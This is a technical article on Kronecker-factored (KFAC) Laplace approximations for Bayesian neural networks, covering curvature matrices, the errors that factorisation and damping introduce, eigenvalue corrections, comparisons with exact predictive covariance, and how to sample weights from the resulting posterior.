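# Kronecker-Factored Laplace Approximations for Neural Networks and the Choice of Posterior Variance Scale

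## From trained weights to a Gaussian posterior

A Laplace approximation turns one trained neural network into a probability distribution over many networks. It places a Gaussian around the trained weights and sets its spread from the curvature of the training loss. The Gaussian is narrow in directions where a small change to the weights would make the fit much worse, and wide where it would hardly matter. Predictions are then averaged over this distribution. The full Gaussian is far too large to store for a modern network, so a common approach is to approximate each layer's curvature by a product of two small matrices, its Kronecker factors. The overall width of the Gaussian is still hard to choose, and researchers disagree about how to do it. Too large a width can make the averaged predictions worse than the original network's, while too small a width leaves them the same.

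The Laplace approximation is meant to address overconfidence, which *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) lists among the main limitations of neural networks. Ordinary training produces one setting of the weights and doesn't record which other settings would have fitted the data about as well. Most methods that address this require changes to training. Deep ensembles need several training runs, and variational methods need a different training procedure. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) points out that the Laplace approximation can be applied to an already trained network, even one downloaded off the shelf.

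MacKay (1992) brought the Laplace approximation to neural networks in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, and usually gets the credit for it. Slightly earlier, Denker and LeCun had introduced the core of the idea in *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*. They put a Gaussian around the weights of a trained network, using one second derivative per weight, and derived error bars for the network's outputs. Their formula contained a scale factor for the overall confidence in the training data. As that factor grows without limit, the Gaussian shrinks to a point, leaving the ordinary network. They conceded in a footnote that the factor was "not as easily measurable as we would like".

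### The trained network as the most probable one

Training means searching for weights w that make a loss small. For a dataset D of N inputs xₙ with labels yₙ, the usual loss is a sum of errors plus a penalty on large weights, called weight decay:

L(w) = ∑ₙ ℓ(f(xₙ, w), yₙ) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

Here f(x, w) is the network's output, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

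Both terms have a probabilistic reading. The *likelihood*, p(D | w), is the probability of the observed labels under a network with weights w. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Squared error is, up to constants, minus the logarithm of a Gaussian density centred on the network's output. The first term is therefore −log p(D | w). The *prior*, p(w), describes how plausible different weights are before we see any data. A Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance 1/λ for every weight has a negative log density equal to the weight-decay term, (λ/2)‖w‖², plus a constant. λ is therefore called the prior precision, where precision means the inverse of variance.

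Bayes' rule combines the two into the *posterior*, the distribution over weights once the data are in:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The denominator, called the marginal likelihood or evidence, does not depend on w. Taking logarithms therefore gives L(w) = −log p(w | D) + constant, so the weights with the lowest loss are also the most probable weights. These weights are called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, written ŵ. In *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, Miani (2026) describes ordinary training as the extreme case of Bayesian inference in which all the probability is on this single point.

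Most training code averages the errors over the N examples instead of summing them as the formula above does. For such code, λ is the weight-decay coefficient multiplied by N. With 50,000 examples and a coefficient of 0.0001, λ is 5.

### A Gaussian from the curvature

The exact posterior is out of reach for a neural network, because p(D) is an integral over every possible setting of the weights. Laplace's device is to replace the loss by a parabola around its minimum. A second-order Taylor expansion gives

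L(w) ≈ L(ŵ) + ½ (w − ŵ)ᵀ H (w − ŵ)

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of L at ŵ. The first-order term has dropped out because the slope is zero at a minimum. Since the posterior is proportional to exp(−L(w)), it becomes

p(w | D) ∝ exp(−½ (w − ŵ)ᵀ H (w − ŵ))

which is the formula of a Gaussian with mean ŵ and covariance H⁻¹. High curvature means low variance. The integral of a Gaussian has a closed form, so the same expansion also yields an estimate of the marginal likelihood.

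For example, suppose a model has a single weight w and predicts w for every input. The data are 24 measurements of an unknown constant with noise of variance 1, and λ = 1. The loss is ½∑ₙ(w − yₙ)² + ½w². Its second derivative is 25, with 24 from the data and 1 from the prior, so the posterior variance is 1/25 = 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.2. With 99 measurements, the second derivative would be 100 and the standard deviation 0.1.

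In that example the loss is exactly a parabola, so the Gaussian is the true posterior, but a neural network's loss need not be a parabola. Adding a term 1000(w − ŵ)⁴ to the loss leaves the curvature at the minimum at 25, so the approximation still has a standard deviation of 0.2. But two standard deviations from the minimum, the loss has now risen by 27.6 instead of 2, so the Gaussian assigns a fairly high density to a weight that fits the data terribly. MacKay, in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, expected the Gaussian to become more accurate as data accumulate, by the central limit theorem. That argument is strongest when the data determine every weight precisely, which they rarely do for a deep network with more weights than training examples.

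### Which curvature matrix

The exact Hessian is a poor choice for deep networks for two reasons. The first is its size. A network with a million weights, which is small by current standards, has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Storing it in single precision takes about four terabytes, and the method also needs its inverse.

The second problem is that the Hessian may have negative eigenvalues. At a true minimum the loss curves upwards or is flat in every direction, but training seldom stops exactly at one. If the data term has curvature −4 in some direction and λ is 1, the total curvature is −3, and the Gaussian would need a variance of −1/3, which is impossible. According to Miani, the positive definiteness that the derivation relies on fails in practice, and the most common fix is to replace the Hessian with the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN).

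The GGN comes from splitting the Hessian. A network's loss is a composition: weights determine outputs, and outputs determine the loss. The chain rule divides the second derivative of the data term into two parts:

∑ₙ Jₙᵀ Mₙ Jₙ + ∑ₙ ∑ₖ rₙₖ ∇²fₖ(xₙ, w)

Jₙ is the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, and Mₙ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. rₙₖ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the k-th output, which for squared error is the ordinary residual. The GGN is only the first part. Because squared error and cross-entropy are convex in the outputs, Mₙ has no negative eigenvalues, so the GGN has none either, even if the Hessian does.

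The part of the Hessian that the GGN discards is zero if the network is linear in its weights or fits every example perfectly. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) bounds the error in terms of the residuals, so the GGN approximates the Hessian better when the network fits the data better. Using the GGN also means treating the network, to some degree, as a linear function of its weights.

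The Fisher information matrix, which comes from statistics, is a second matrix with no negative eigenvalues. It measures how quickly the network's predicted distribution changes as the weights change. For each training input xₙ, we take the gradient of log p(y | xₙ, w) with respect to the weights, form its outer product with itself, and average over labels y drawn from the network's own prediction. The Fisher is the sum of these averages over the training inputs.

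The two definitions give the same matrix for the usual losses. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) showed that they coincide whenever the network's outputs are the natural parameters of an exponential family. This covers the logits of a softmax classifier (the raw scores before conversion to probabilities) and the mean of a Gaussian with fixed variance. In such a family, the label appears in the log-probability only in a term that is linear in the outputs, so the second derivative Mₙ does not depend on the label, and averaging over labels leaves it unchanged. Daxberger and colleagues therefore use the two names interchangeably.

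The *empirical* Fisher uses the actual training label where the true Fisher averages over the network's own predicted labels. This makes the matrix depend on how well the network fits. Under squared error, each example's contribution is multiplied by its squared residual. In the one-weight model with 24 measurements that all lie about 0.1 from the prediction, the true Fisher is still 24, but the empirical Fisher is 24 × 0.01 = 0.24. With λ = 1, using the empirical Fisher raises the posterior standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.9, close to the prior's 1. Under cross-entropy, both matrices shrink as the fit improves, but at different rates. For a two-class network that gives probability 0.99 to the correct label, the output curvature is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, while the empirical version is 0.01² = 0.0001, about a hundred times too small.

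Some authors defend the empirical Fisher because it approaches the true Fisher near a minimum. Kunstner and colleagues reply that this requires both a correctly specified model and enough data relative to the model's capacity, and deep networks seldom meet both conditions. In their logistic-regression examples, the two matrices disagreed even at the minimum when the data violated the model's assumptions, although accuracy there was at least 85%. The true Fisher also need not take more computation, since a single label sampled from the network's prediction gives an unbiased estimate of it with the same amount of work. Third parties have re-implemented Kronecker-factored methods with the empirical Fisher, so two programs described as using the "Fisher" can produce posteriors of very different widths from the same network.

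With C for the GGN or Fisher summed over the training set, and I for the identity matrix, the approximate posterior is a Gaussian with mean ŵ and

covariance = (C + λI)⁻¹

Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX*, write it in this form. They note that the linearised construction behind the GGN has the further advantage of giving a valid covariance at any setting of the weights, even if training stopped a little short of the minimum.

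In a direction where C has eigenvalue c, the posterior variance is 1/(c + λ). If the data strongly constrain the weights in that direction, c is large and λ has little effect, but if c is zero, the variance is 1/λ, the same as in the prior. Deep networks have very many directions where c is zero, because the rank of the GGN cannot exceed the number of examples times the number of outputs. For a network with 10 million weights and 50,000 training images in ten classes, the rank is at most 500,000, so at least 9.5 million directions keep the prior variance. In those directions, λ alone determines how far the sampled weights are from the trained ones.

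### Predictions and how to score them

To predict the label y of a new input x, one averages the predictions of all possible networks, each weighted by its posterior density. With q(w) for the Gaussian above, this *Bayesian model average* is

p(y | x, D) ≈ ∫ p(y | x, w) q(w) dw

If two equally probable networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.45, the average is 0.70. Averaging changes the prediction only where the networks disagree, making it less certain. The integral has no exact solution for a deep network, and the choice of approximation matters a good deal.

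Accuracy is not enough to evaluate such predictions, because averaging may change the top class's probability without changing which class is on top. Three other tests are common in the literature.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −ln p over test examples, where p is the probability the model gives to the true label. An example with p = 0.8 contributes 0.22 and one with p = 0.01 contributes 4.6, so one confident mistake adds about as much to the total as twenty predictions with p = 0.8.

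Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy. One sorts the predictions into bins by the probability of the top class, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. If a network makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.9 and 80 are right, the gap is 0.1. A low ECE does not make a model useful. On a balanced two-class problem, a model that assigns probability 0.5 to each class for every input has an ECE of zero, but its NLL of 0.69 reflects its poor predictions.

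Out-of-distribution testing uses inputs of a kind absent from training, such as photographs of clothing shown to a classifier of handwritten digits. No label is correct for these inputs, so the score measures how well low confidence separates them from familiar ones. If the posterior is so wide that every prediction is nearly uniform, confidence will be low on both clothing and digits, so confidence on unfamiliar inputs is informative only alongside the results on familiar ones.

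## How Kronecker factors make the posterior tractable

The full covariance (C + λI)⁻¹ is infeasible to compute for all but very small models. Denker and LeCun's diagonal version is easy to compute but treats the weights as independent. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC) approximates the correlations between weights in the same layer and needs a moderate multiple of the memory the network itself uses.

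Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, used KFAC to train networks faster by rescaling gradient steps by the curvature. Tom Heskes had published a closely related method in 2000. In 2018, Ritter, Botev and Barber, in *A Scalable Laplace Approximation for Neural Networks*, built a Laplace posterior from the same Kronecker factors, using only two square matrices per layer.

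### One layer and one example

A fully connected layer multiplies its input vector a by a weight matrix W, giving s = Wa, and then applies a nonlinearity to s. Appending a constant 1 to a lets W include the bias. Let g be the gradient of the loss −log p(y | x, w) with respect to s. The weight Wᵢⱼ affects the loss only through sᵢ, and ∂sᵢ/∂Wᵢⱼ = aⱼ, so the derivative of the loss with respect to Wᵢⱼ is gᵢaⱼ. The derivatives for the whole layer form the outer product gaᵀ.

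Stacking the columns of this matrix gives one long vector, a ⊗ g. The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry of the left-hand array by that entry times the whole right-hand array. For example, (1, 2) ⊗ (3, 5) = (3, 5, 6, 10). One example's Fisher matrix is the outer product of this vector with itself, averaged over the network's predicted labels. Kronecker products obey the rule

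(a ⊗ g)(a ⊗ g)ᵀ = aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ

and the layer's input a does not depend on the label, so the averaging affects only ggᵀ. For a single example, then, the layer's curvature is exactly the Kronecker product of a matrix about its inputs and a matrix about its output gradients.

The same holds for the other curvature matrices. For the GGN, the right-hand matrix contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the network's outputs, carried back to s by the chain rule. Even the full Hessian of a layer has this form on one example because s is linear in W, as Ritter, Botev and Barber point out in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2018). They use the Fisher in their experiments instead because it cannot have negative eigenvalues.

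Methods differ in how they obtain the right-hand matrix. Martens and Grosse estimate it by random sampling, which limits the computation needed when the network has many outputs. In 2017, Botev, Ritter and Barber proposed a recursion that starts from the second derivatives at the output and works backwards layer by layer. It takes one backward pass per data point, and the results are then averaged over the data. *A Framework for Strategic Discovery of Credible Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Singh, Farrell-Maupin and Faghihi, 2024) uses this recursion for networks that stand in for physical simulations.

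### From one example to the training set

The curvature for the whole training set is a sum of N such Kronecker products, and a sum of Kronecker products is generally not a Kronecker product itself. KFAC forces it into that form by averaging the two kinds of matrix separately:

C ≈ N · A ⊗ G, where A is the average of aaᵀ and G is the average of ggᵀ

KFAC replaces the mean of the products with the product of the means. Suppose a layer has a single weight and the training set has two examples, with squared inputs 1 and 9 and squared gradients 9 and 1. Both products are 9, so the true mean is 9. The separate means are both 5, so KFAC gives 25. This overstates the curvature almost threefold, and if the data determine the weight well, its posterior variance comes out almost three times too small. If the squared gradients are instead 1 and 9, the products are 1 and 81, with a mean of 41. KFAC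 still gives 25, so the variance is too large.

The error in each case is the covariance between squared inputs and squared gradients, −16 in the first and +16 in the second. KFAC is exact if the two are uncorrelated. Immer, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations*, note that it is exact for a single-layer linear model. With squared error, this is because the right-hand matrix is the same for every example and so cannot correlate with the inputs.

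With more than one weight, the factorisation can also move curvature from one direction to another. For example, suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and there are two training examples. In the first, the first input is 1, the gradient at the first output is 1, and the other input and gradient are zero. The second example is the same with the two inputs and the two outputs swapped. The data then constrain two of the four weights, each with curvature 1, and leave the other two unconstrained. Both A and G are half the identity matrix, so KFAC preserves the total curvature of 2 but spreads it evenly, giving each of the four weights a curvature of 2 × ½ × ½ = ½.

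With λ = 0.1, the exact variances are 0.91 for the constrained weights and 10 for the free ones, while KFAC gives 1.67 for all of them. On an input like the first example, where the prediction depends on a constrained weight, KFAC gives nearly twice the correct variance. If the prediction depended on a free weight, KFAC would give about a sixth of the correct variance.

Martens and Grosse call the step "a major approximation" and doubt that any realistic assumptions would make it exact. They derive a formula for the error. For two weights with inputs a₁ and a₂ and output gradients g₁ and g₂, it is

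κ(a₁, a₂, g₁, g₂) + E[a₁] κ(a₂, g₁, g₂) + E[a₂] κ(a₁, g₁, g₂)

where E is an average over the data and κ is a cumulant, a generalisation of the covariance to three or more variables. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for jointly Gaussian variables, so KFAC should be accurate to the extent that inputs and gradients look jointly Gaussian. Martens and Grosse know of no argument that they should.

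They checked the formula on a small network with five hidden layers of 20 units, partly trained on shrunken images of handwritten digits. Summed over all pairs of weights in the four middle layers, the error was 2,894, against an upper bound of 4,135 computed from the cumulants. This supports the formula, but the sums have no natural unit, so we can't judge from them whether the error is small. Their side-by-side picture of the exact and approximate matrices for the same network is better evidence of accuracy, and it shows that KFAC reproduces the coarse structure. A coarse match may be enough for an optimiser, which can correct a bad step at the next one, but a Laplace posterior has no later step, so any error in the curvature remains in the variances.

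The factor N in the formula for C depends on how the two Kronecker factors are defined. The appendix to *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (Immer, Korzepa and Bauer, 2021) defines both as sums over the data. Their product then contains N² terms where the true sum has N, so it must be divided by N. The appendix omits this division, while Immer, van der Ouderaa and colleagues include it and explain why it is necessary. Taken literally, the appendix's formula overstates the curvature by a factor of N. With 50,000 examples, that makes the posterior standard deviation more than 200 times too small in well-determined directions.

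### Treating the layers as independent

The formulas so far give one block of the curvature matrix per layer. The full matrix also has blocks for pairs of different layers, which the standard KFAC posterior sets to zero. Martens and Grosse justify this by saying they expect the best predictors of a weight's derivative to be other derivatives from the same layer, followed by those from adjacent layers. They also built a version that accounts for adjacent layers. It made about as much progress per second in training as the simpler block-diagonal version, which they concluded was probably the better choice overall.

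Treating layers as independent makes the posterior less accurate because it ignores correlations between their weights. Suppose a network computes w₂w₁x and both trained weights equal 1. The noise variance is 1, the squared inputs sum to 24, and λ = 1. The data determine the product of the weights well but not the individual weights, because an increase in one can offset a decrease in the other. In the exact Laplace posterior, each weight has a variance of 0.51, and their correlation is −0.96. Near the trained weights, the change in the output at x = 1 is approximately the sum of the changes in the two weights, which has a variance of only 0.04.

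Without the block that links the layers, each weight has a curvature of 25 and a variance of 1/25 = 0.04. The output variance is then 0.08, twice the exact value, even though the variance of each weight is more than ten times too small. This happens because the approximation ignores how changes in one layer can offset changes in the other. The width of the posterior over the weights is therefore a poor guide to how much the predictions will vary.

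### Memory and computing time

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the curvature matrix has 10¹² entries. The two Kronecker factors have a million entries each, so storing them takes eight megabytes instead of four terabytes.

The factors also make inversion faster, because (A ⊗ G)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ ⊗ G⁻¹. The number of operations needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its size, so this layer needs on the order of 10⁹ operations with the factors and 10¹⁸ without them. We can also multiply by A ⊗ G without writing it out, because if V is a matrix of the same shape as W, multiplying its stacked columns by A ⊗ G gives the stacked columns of GVA. According to Ritter and colleagues, computing the factors takes about as much computation as one extra training pass over the data.

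In real networks, the factors take up much more space than the weights. Lee, Humt and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Model Uncertainty of Neural Networks in Sparse Information Form*, counted the stored numbers for several image classifiers. For ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 11.7 million weights, the KFAC factors contain 95 million numbers and occupy 362 megabytes, compared with 45 megabytes for a diagonal approximation. For ResNet-152, they occupy about 1.5 gigabytes. The factors contain six to eight times as many numbers as the weights in the ResNets, and thirteen times as many in DenseNet-121, a network with many narrow layers. The ratio for a square fully connected layer would be two.

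### Convolutions and other shared weights

The difference comes mostly from the shape of convolutional layers. A convolution applies the same small weight matrix to every patch of an image, and each patch is an input vector a. With 3 × 3 patches and c channels in and out, a has 9c entries and the layer has 9c² weights. A has 81c² entries and G has c², so together the factors have about nine times as many entries as the layer has weights.

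The Kronecker factorization is also no longer exact for a single example when a layer shares weights. If the layer uses its weights at T positions, the gradient is a sum of T outer products, g₁a₁ᵀ + … + g_Ta_Tᵀ. The outer product of the flattened gradient with itself has T² terms, including cross terms between different positions, and these terms don't combine into one Kronecker product.

The usual approximation, which goes back to Grosse and Martens's 2016 paper on convolution layers, drops the terms for pairs of different positions. It treats each position as a separate training example, summing the aaᵀ matrices over positions and averaging the ggᵀ matrices. Suppose a single shared weight acts at two positions, with inputs of 1 and gradients of 1 at both. The full gradient is 2 and its square is 4, but the approximation gives 2. If the gradients are instead 1 and −1, they cancel and the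 true curvature is 0, but the approximation still gives 2.

An alternative, suited to networks that pool over their positions at the end, averages the inputs and sums the gradients across positions before forming the matrices. This gives the right answer in both of these cases. It fails when the inputs differ in sign as well. With inputs of 1 and −1 and gradients of 1 and −1, the true curvature is 4, but the average input is 0, so the approximate curvature is 0. Neither treatment is best for every architecture, and two KFAC posteriors for the same convolutional network may differ in width solely because they treat positions differently.

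### Adding the prior

The posterior precision of a layer, meaning the inverse of its covariance, is N · A ⊗ G + λI. Adding the prior term λI generally destroys the Kronecker form, so one can no longer invert the two factors separately. Ritter and colleagues restored the form by adding part of the prior to each factor. With N divided evenly between the factors, their precision is

(√N · A + √λ · I) ⊗ (√N · G + √λ · I)

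This operation is called damping, a term from optimisation, where it limits the size of each step because the quadratic approximation to the loss is reliable only near the current parameters. Heskes added a fixed multiple of the identity to both factors. Martens and Grosse adjusted the amount during training and also rescaled each step using the exact Fisher, because they found that simple damping gave poor steps even with the best amount at every iteration. Neither the adjustment nor the rescaling has a counterpart in a Laplace posterior.

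Since the damped precision is a Kronecker product, so is the covariance, and the layer's weights follow a *matrix normal* distribution. This is a Gaussian over matrices in which the covariance between two weights is the product of two numbers, one that depends only on their outputs and one that depends only on their inputs. Sampling from it is easy because it requires only a square root of each small matrix. The distribution is also restrictive, because if the weight from input 1 to some output has four times the variance of the weight from input 2 to that output, the same ratio must hold for every other output.

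Multiplying out the damped precision gives

N · A ⊗ G + λI + √(Nλ) · (A ⊗ I + I ⊗ G)

The first two terms are the precision we wanted. The others are a by-product, and because A and G have no negative eigenvalues, they can only raise the precision and shrink the posterior. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer call this an artificial and uncontrolled concentration, since the prior precision now multiplies the curvature factors instead of only being added to their product.

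The size of the effect depends on the direction. Let a now be an eigenvalue of A and g an eigenvalue of G. In the corresponding direction, the intended precision is Nag + λ, but damping gives (√N·a + √λ)(√N·g + √λ). With N = 50,000 and λ = 1, the two compare as follows.

| Eigenvalue a | Eigenvalue g | Intended precision | Damped precision | Variance too small by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
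| 1 | 1 | 50,001 | 50,448 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 6 | 230 | 38 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 225 | 225 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Damping hardly matters if both eigenvalues are large, and has no effect if both are zero. It distorts the posterior most when the inputs vary a lot in some direction but the loss barely responds. With a = 1 and g = 0.0001, the intended precision is 6, with 5 from the data and 1 from the prior. Damping raises it to about 230, so the standard deviation falls from 0.41 to 0.07. Getting the same variance without damping would require a λ of about 225. With g = 0, the data provide no information and the posterior should be as wide as the prior, but damping makes its variance 225 times smaller. Deep networks have many directions with little or no curvature, so damping can remove much of the posterior's spread.

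The damped precision also depends on how one divides N between the factors, even though the product N · A ⊗ G does not. In the row with g = 0.0001, multiplying A by all of N gives 50,001 × 1.0001, or about 50,006, while multiplying G by all of N gives 2 × 6 = 12. Dividing N evenly is therefore a convention that strongly affects the result, and a value of λ tuned with damping does not mean the same thing in a program that handles the prior differently.

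The approximation is also unnecessary, as Immer, Korzepa and Bauer show. Write A = U S Uᵀ and G = V T Vᵀ, where the columns of U and V are eigenvectors and S and T are diagonal matrices of eigenvalues. The eigenvectors of A ⊗ G are then the columns of U ⊗ V. The identity matrix looks the same in any set of perpendicular axes, so adding λI leaves the eigenvectors alone and adds λ to every eigenvalue:

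N · A ⊗ G + λI = (U ⊗ V)(N · S ⊗ T + λI)(U ⊗ V)ᵀ

To invert this matrix or take its square root, one applies the operation to each eigenvalue Nag + λ and leaves the eigenvectors in factored form. The amount of computation stays of the same order, and the only extra storage is for the eigenvalues, which need very little space compared with the matrices of eigenvectors. Trying another value of λ requires no new pass over the data or new decomposition.

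With the exact prior, the distribution is still Gaussian and easy to sample, but in general no longer matrix normal, because 1/(Nag + λ) doesn't factor into a function of a times a function of g. Singh and colleagues chose the exact form so that an additional approximation would not obscure the prior's influence. However, Immer, Korzepa and Bauer found that damping was needed for usable predictions when running the original network with sampled weights, although their own prediction method works without it.

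### Correcting the eigenvalues

Handling the prior exactly does not reduce the error from averaging the two factors separately. Thomas George and colleagues proposed a partial correction in 2018, again for optimisation, and Lee and colleagues applied it to the Laplace approximation. The correction keeps KFAC's eigenvectors but replaces the products of eigenvalues with the mean squared gradient in each direction, measured in another pass over the data. In the one-weight example with squared inputs 1 and 9 and squared gradients 9 and 1, this gives the correct value of 9, whereas averaging the factors separately gives 25.

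For a given set of axes, the corrected eigenvalues give the closest match to the true matrix in the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. The corrected matrix is therefore never further from the true one than KFAC by this measure, although its eigenvectors are still approximate. It requires storing one number per weight in addition to the factors, which raises the total for ResNet-18 from 362 to 407 megabytes.

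Lee and colleagues measured the remaining error on nine small regression datasets, using networks with one hidden layer of 50 or 100 units, for which they could compute the exact block for each layer. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, KFAC's error in the off-diagonal entries was between 0.59 and 0.78, and the correction reduced it to between 0.47 and 0.54. But on the diagonal, the corrected matrix was worse than KFAC on eight of the nine datasets. On the dataset about the energy efficiency of buildings, its diagonal error was 0.34, compared with 0.14 for KFAC. This can happen because the guarantee covers only the matrix as a whole, whose error can fall even when the error on the diagonal rises.

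Their own method adds a diagonal matrix D that makes every diagonal entry exact. The exact diagonal takes little computation because each of its entries is the mean squared gradient of one weight. The corrected eigenvalues already have the right total, so the entries of D must sum to zero, and some will be negative unless the diagonal was already exact. Sampling divides by the square root of D, so it relies on the prior term, or on discarding some eigenvalues, to make these entries positive.

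Discarding eigenvalues also saves memory. Many eigenvalues of the curvature are close to zero, so Lee and colleagues keep only the largest and the few others needed to preserve the Kronecker form of the eigenvectors. For ResNet-18, this reduces storage to 47 megabytes, slightly more than a diagonal approximation needs. In the regression tests, a version that dropped 95% of the eigenvalues had a smaller off-diagonal error than KFAC on five of the nine datasets.

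However, Lee and colleagues found that a more accurate matrix did not lead to better uncertainty estimates on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. All the Laplace variants, including the diagonal one, performed about equally well. They attribute this to N and λ, which they treated as free settings and tuned separately for each method over 100 random combinations. This tuning may well compensate for an error in the posterior's overall width, but it can't restore missing correlations, so the result also suggests that those correlations mattered little for the scores they used.

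### KFAC against the exact predictive covariance

Results on small regression networks don't show how KFAC compares with the exact Laplace posterior on larger models. Fifen, Karambal and Hennig (2026) make this comparison on two image classifiers in *Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature for Computational Uncertainty in Linear Algebra*. One is a convolutional network with 11,878 weights, trained on FashionMNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. The other is a nine-layer residual network with 672,890 weights, trained on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

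The comparison uses covariances of the network's outputs, not of its weights. If J contains the derivatives of the ten outputs for a test image with respect to the weights, the covariance of those outputs is, to first order, J(C + λI)⁻¹Jᵀ. An iterative method can compute this 10 × 10 matrix almost exactly, without forming C, by solving a linear system for each row of J. For CIFAR-10, the remaining relative error was below one part in a million.

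The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the exact Gaussian to the approximate one, averaged over test images. It is zero for a perfect match and larger when the variance is too small than when it is too large by the same factor. With ten outputs, doubling the exact covariance gives a divergence of 0.97, and halving it gives 1.53. The table also compares the total variance over all test images with the exact total. This comparison is calculated from the logarithms that Fifen and colleagues report, assuming they are natural logarithms.

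| Dataset | Approximation | KL divergence | Total variance relative to exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | KFAC | 0.98 | 1.44 |
| FashionMNIST | Diagonal | 5.25 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | KFAC | 0.39 | 1.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | Diagonal | 0.36 | 1.46 |

KFAC is far closer than the diagonal to the exact covariance on FashionMNIST, but slightly further from it on CIFAR-10. Fifen and colleagues call KFAC the best of the existing full-rank methods on both datasets, but their figures support this only for FashionMNIST. KFAC's total predictive variance was too large in both tests, although their introduction warns that structured approximations, including KFAC, underestimate the posterior variance in the directions they neglect. The toy examples above show two ways KFAC can overestimate predictive variance: the factorisation can spread curvature away from the directions that predictions depend on,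 and treating layers as independent removes the compensation between them.

Part of KFAC's error may be just a wrong overall scale, which rescaling the posterior would correct. On CIFAR-10, a covariance 1.59 times too large in every direction would have a KL divergence of 0.46, more than KFAC's 0.39. On FashionMNIST, a covariance 1.44 times too large in every direction would have a KL divergence of only 0.30, well below the observed 0.98, so the covariance must also have the wrong shape, which rescaling would not correct.

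The paper's new method builds on the Lanczos algorithm, which explores a large matrix by repeatedly multiplying it by vectors. The standard version assigns no variance to unexplored directions, so Fifen and colleagues add an estimate of the missing variance. Their covariance reached a KL divergence of 0.016 on FashionMNIST with 1,000 explored directions, and less than 0.0001 on CIFAR-10 with 500. The method needs a lot of memory because each direction is a vector with one entry per weight. For the CIFAR-10 network, 500 directions take about 1.3 gigabytes, while the network itself takes less than three megabytes.

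Several features of the set-up limit what we can conclude about KFAC from the comparison. Fifen and colleagues computed the curvature from only 200 training images and multiplied it by 250 to represent 50,000. With ten outputs per image, the resulting matrix has rank at most 2,000, so on CIFAR-10 more than 99% of the directions have no curvature and keep the prior variance. Approximation can introduce little error in those directions, which may be why KFAC and the diagonal score so similarly. The prior precision was about 350 for FashionMNIST and 2,900 for CIFAR-10. They fitted it to the 200 images by marginal likelihood and then multiplied it by 250 too, without refitting it to the enlarged curvature. They also removed the batch normalisation layers from the CIFAR-10 network because their software does not support KFAC with them.

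Fifen and colleagues also don't say clearly whether they scaled the curvature for the KFAC posterior in the table. Another method in the comparison uses KFAC as an ingredient, and for that method they fitted KFAC to the 200 images without multiplying the curvature by 250. If they did the same for the KFAC posterior, its curvature was 250 times too small relative to the prior, and this alone could account for the excess variance.

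Closeness to the exact covariance also had little effect on prediction quality. On FashionMNIST, the exact Laplace posterior had a test NLL of 0.250, the diagonal approximation 0.254, KFAC 0.260 and the original network 0.261. The diagonal predicted better than KFAC even though its covariance was much further from the exact one. On CIFAR-10, KFAC had an NLL of 0.372 and the diagonal 0.368, with standard errors of about 0.014, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

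## Averaging sampled networks, and why the variance scale matters

An approximate covariance affects predictions only when we average over the posterior. The most direct way to do this with a KFAC posterior is to draw complete sets of weights from the Gaussian, run the original network with each set, and average the predictions. This method, called weight sampling, takes little code and works for any architecture, but the results depend heavily on the posterior's width.

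### Drawing a network

For a damped posterior, where each layer's weights follow a matrix normal distribution, the procedure is as follows.

1. For each layer, find a square root of each inverted factor, so that PPᵀ = (√N · A + √λ · I)⁻¹ and QQᵀ = (√N · G + √λ · I)⁻¹. The usual choice is the Cholesky factor, a triangular matrix.
2. Fill a matrix Z, of the same shape as the layer's trained weights Ŵ, with independent draws from a standard normal distribution.
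3. Multiply the noise on both sides and add the trained weights: W = Ŵ + QZPᵀ.
4. Once every layer has new weights, run the network and record its predicted probabilities.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are S sets of predictions, and average the probabilities.

Multiplying by Q gives the noise the right correlations between outputs, and multiplying by Pᵀ does the same for inputs. In a layer with a single weight and damped factors of 4 and 25, the precision is 4 × 25 = 100, so the standard deviation should be 0.1. The square roots of the inverted factors are ½ and ⅕, so a noise value of 1.5 moves the weight by 1.5 × ½ × ⅕ = 0.15, or one and a half standard deviations.

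With the exact prior, the columns of U and V are again the eigenvectors of A and G. Each entry of Z now corresponds to one pair of eigenvalues a and g, and we divide it by the square root of the precision in that direction, Nag + λ. The sampled weights are W = Ŵ + VXUᵀ, where X is the resulting matrix.

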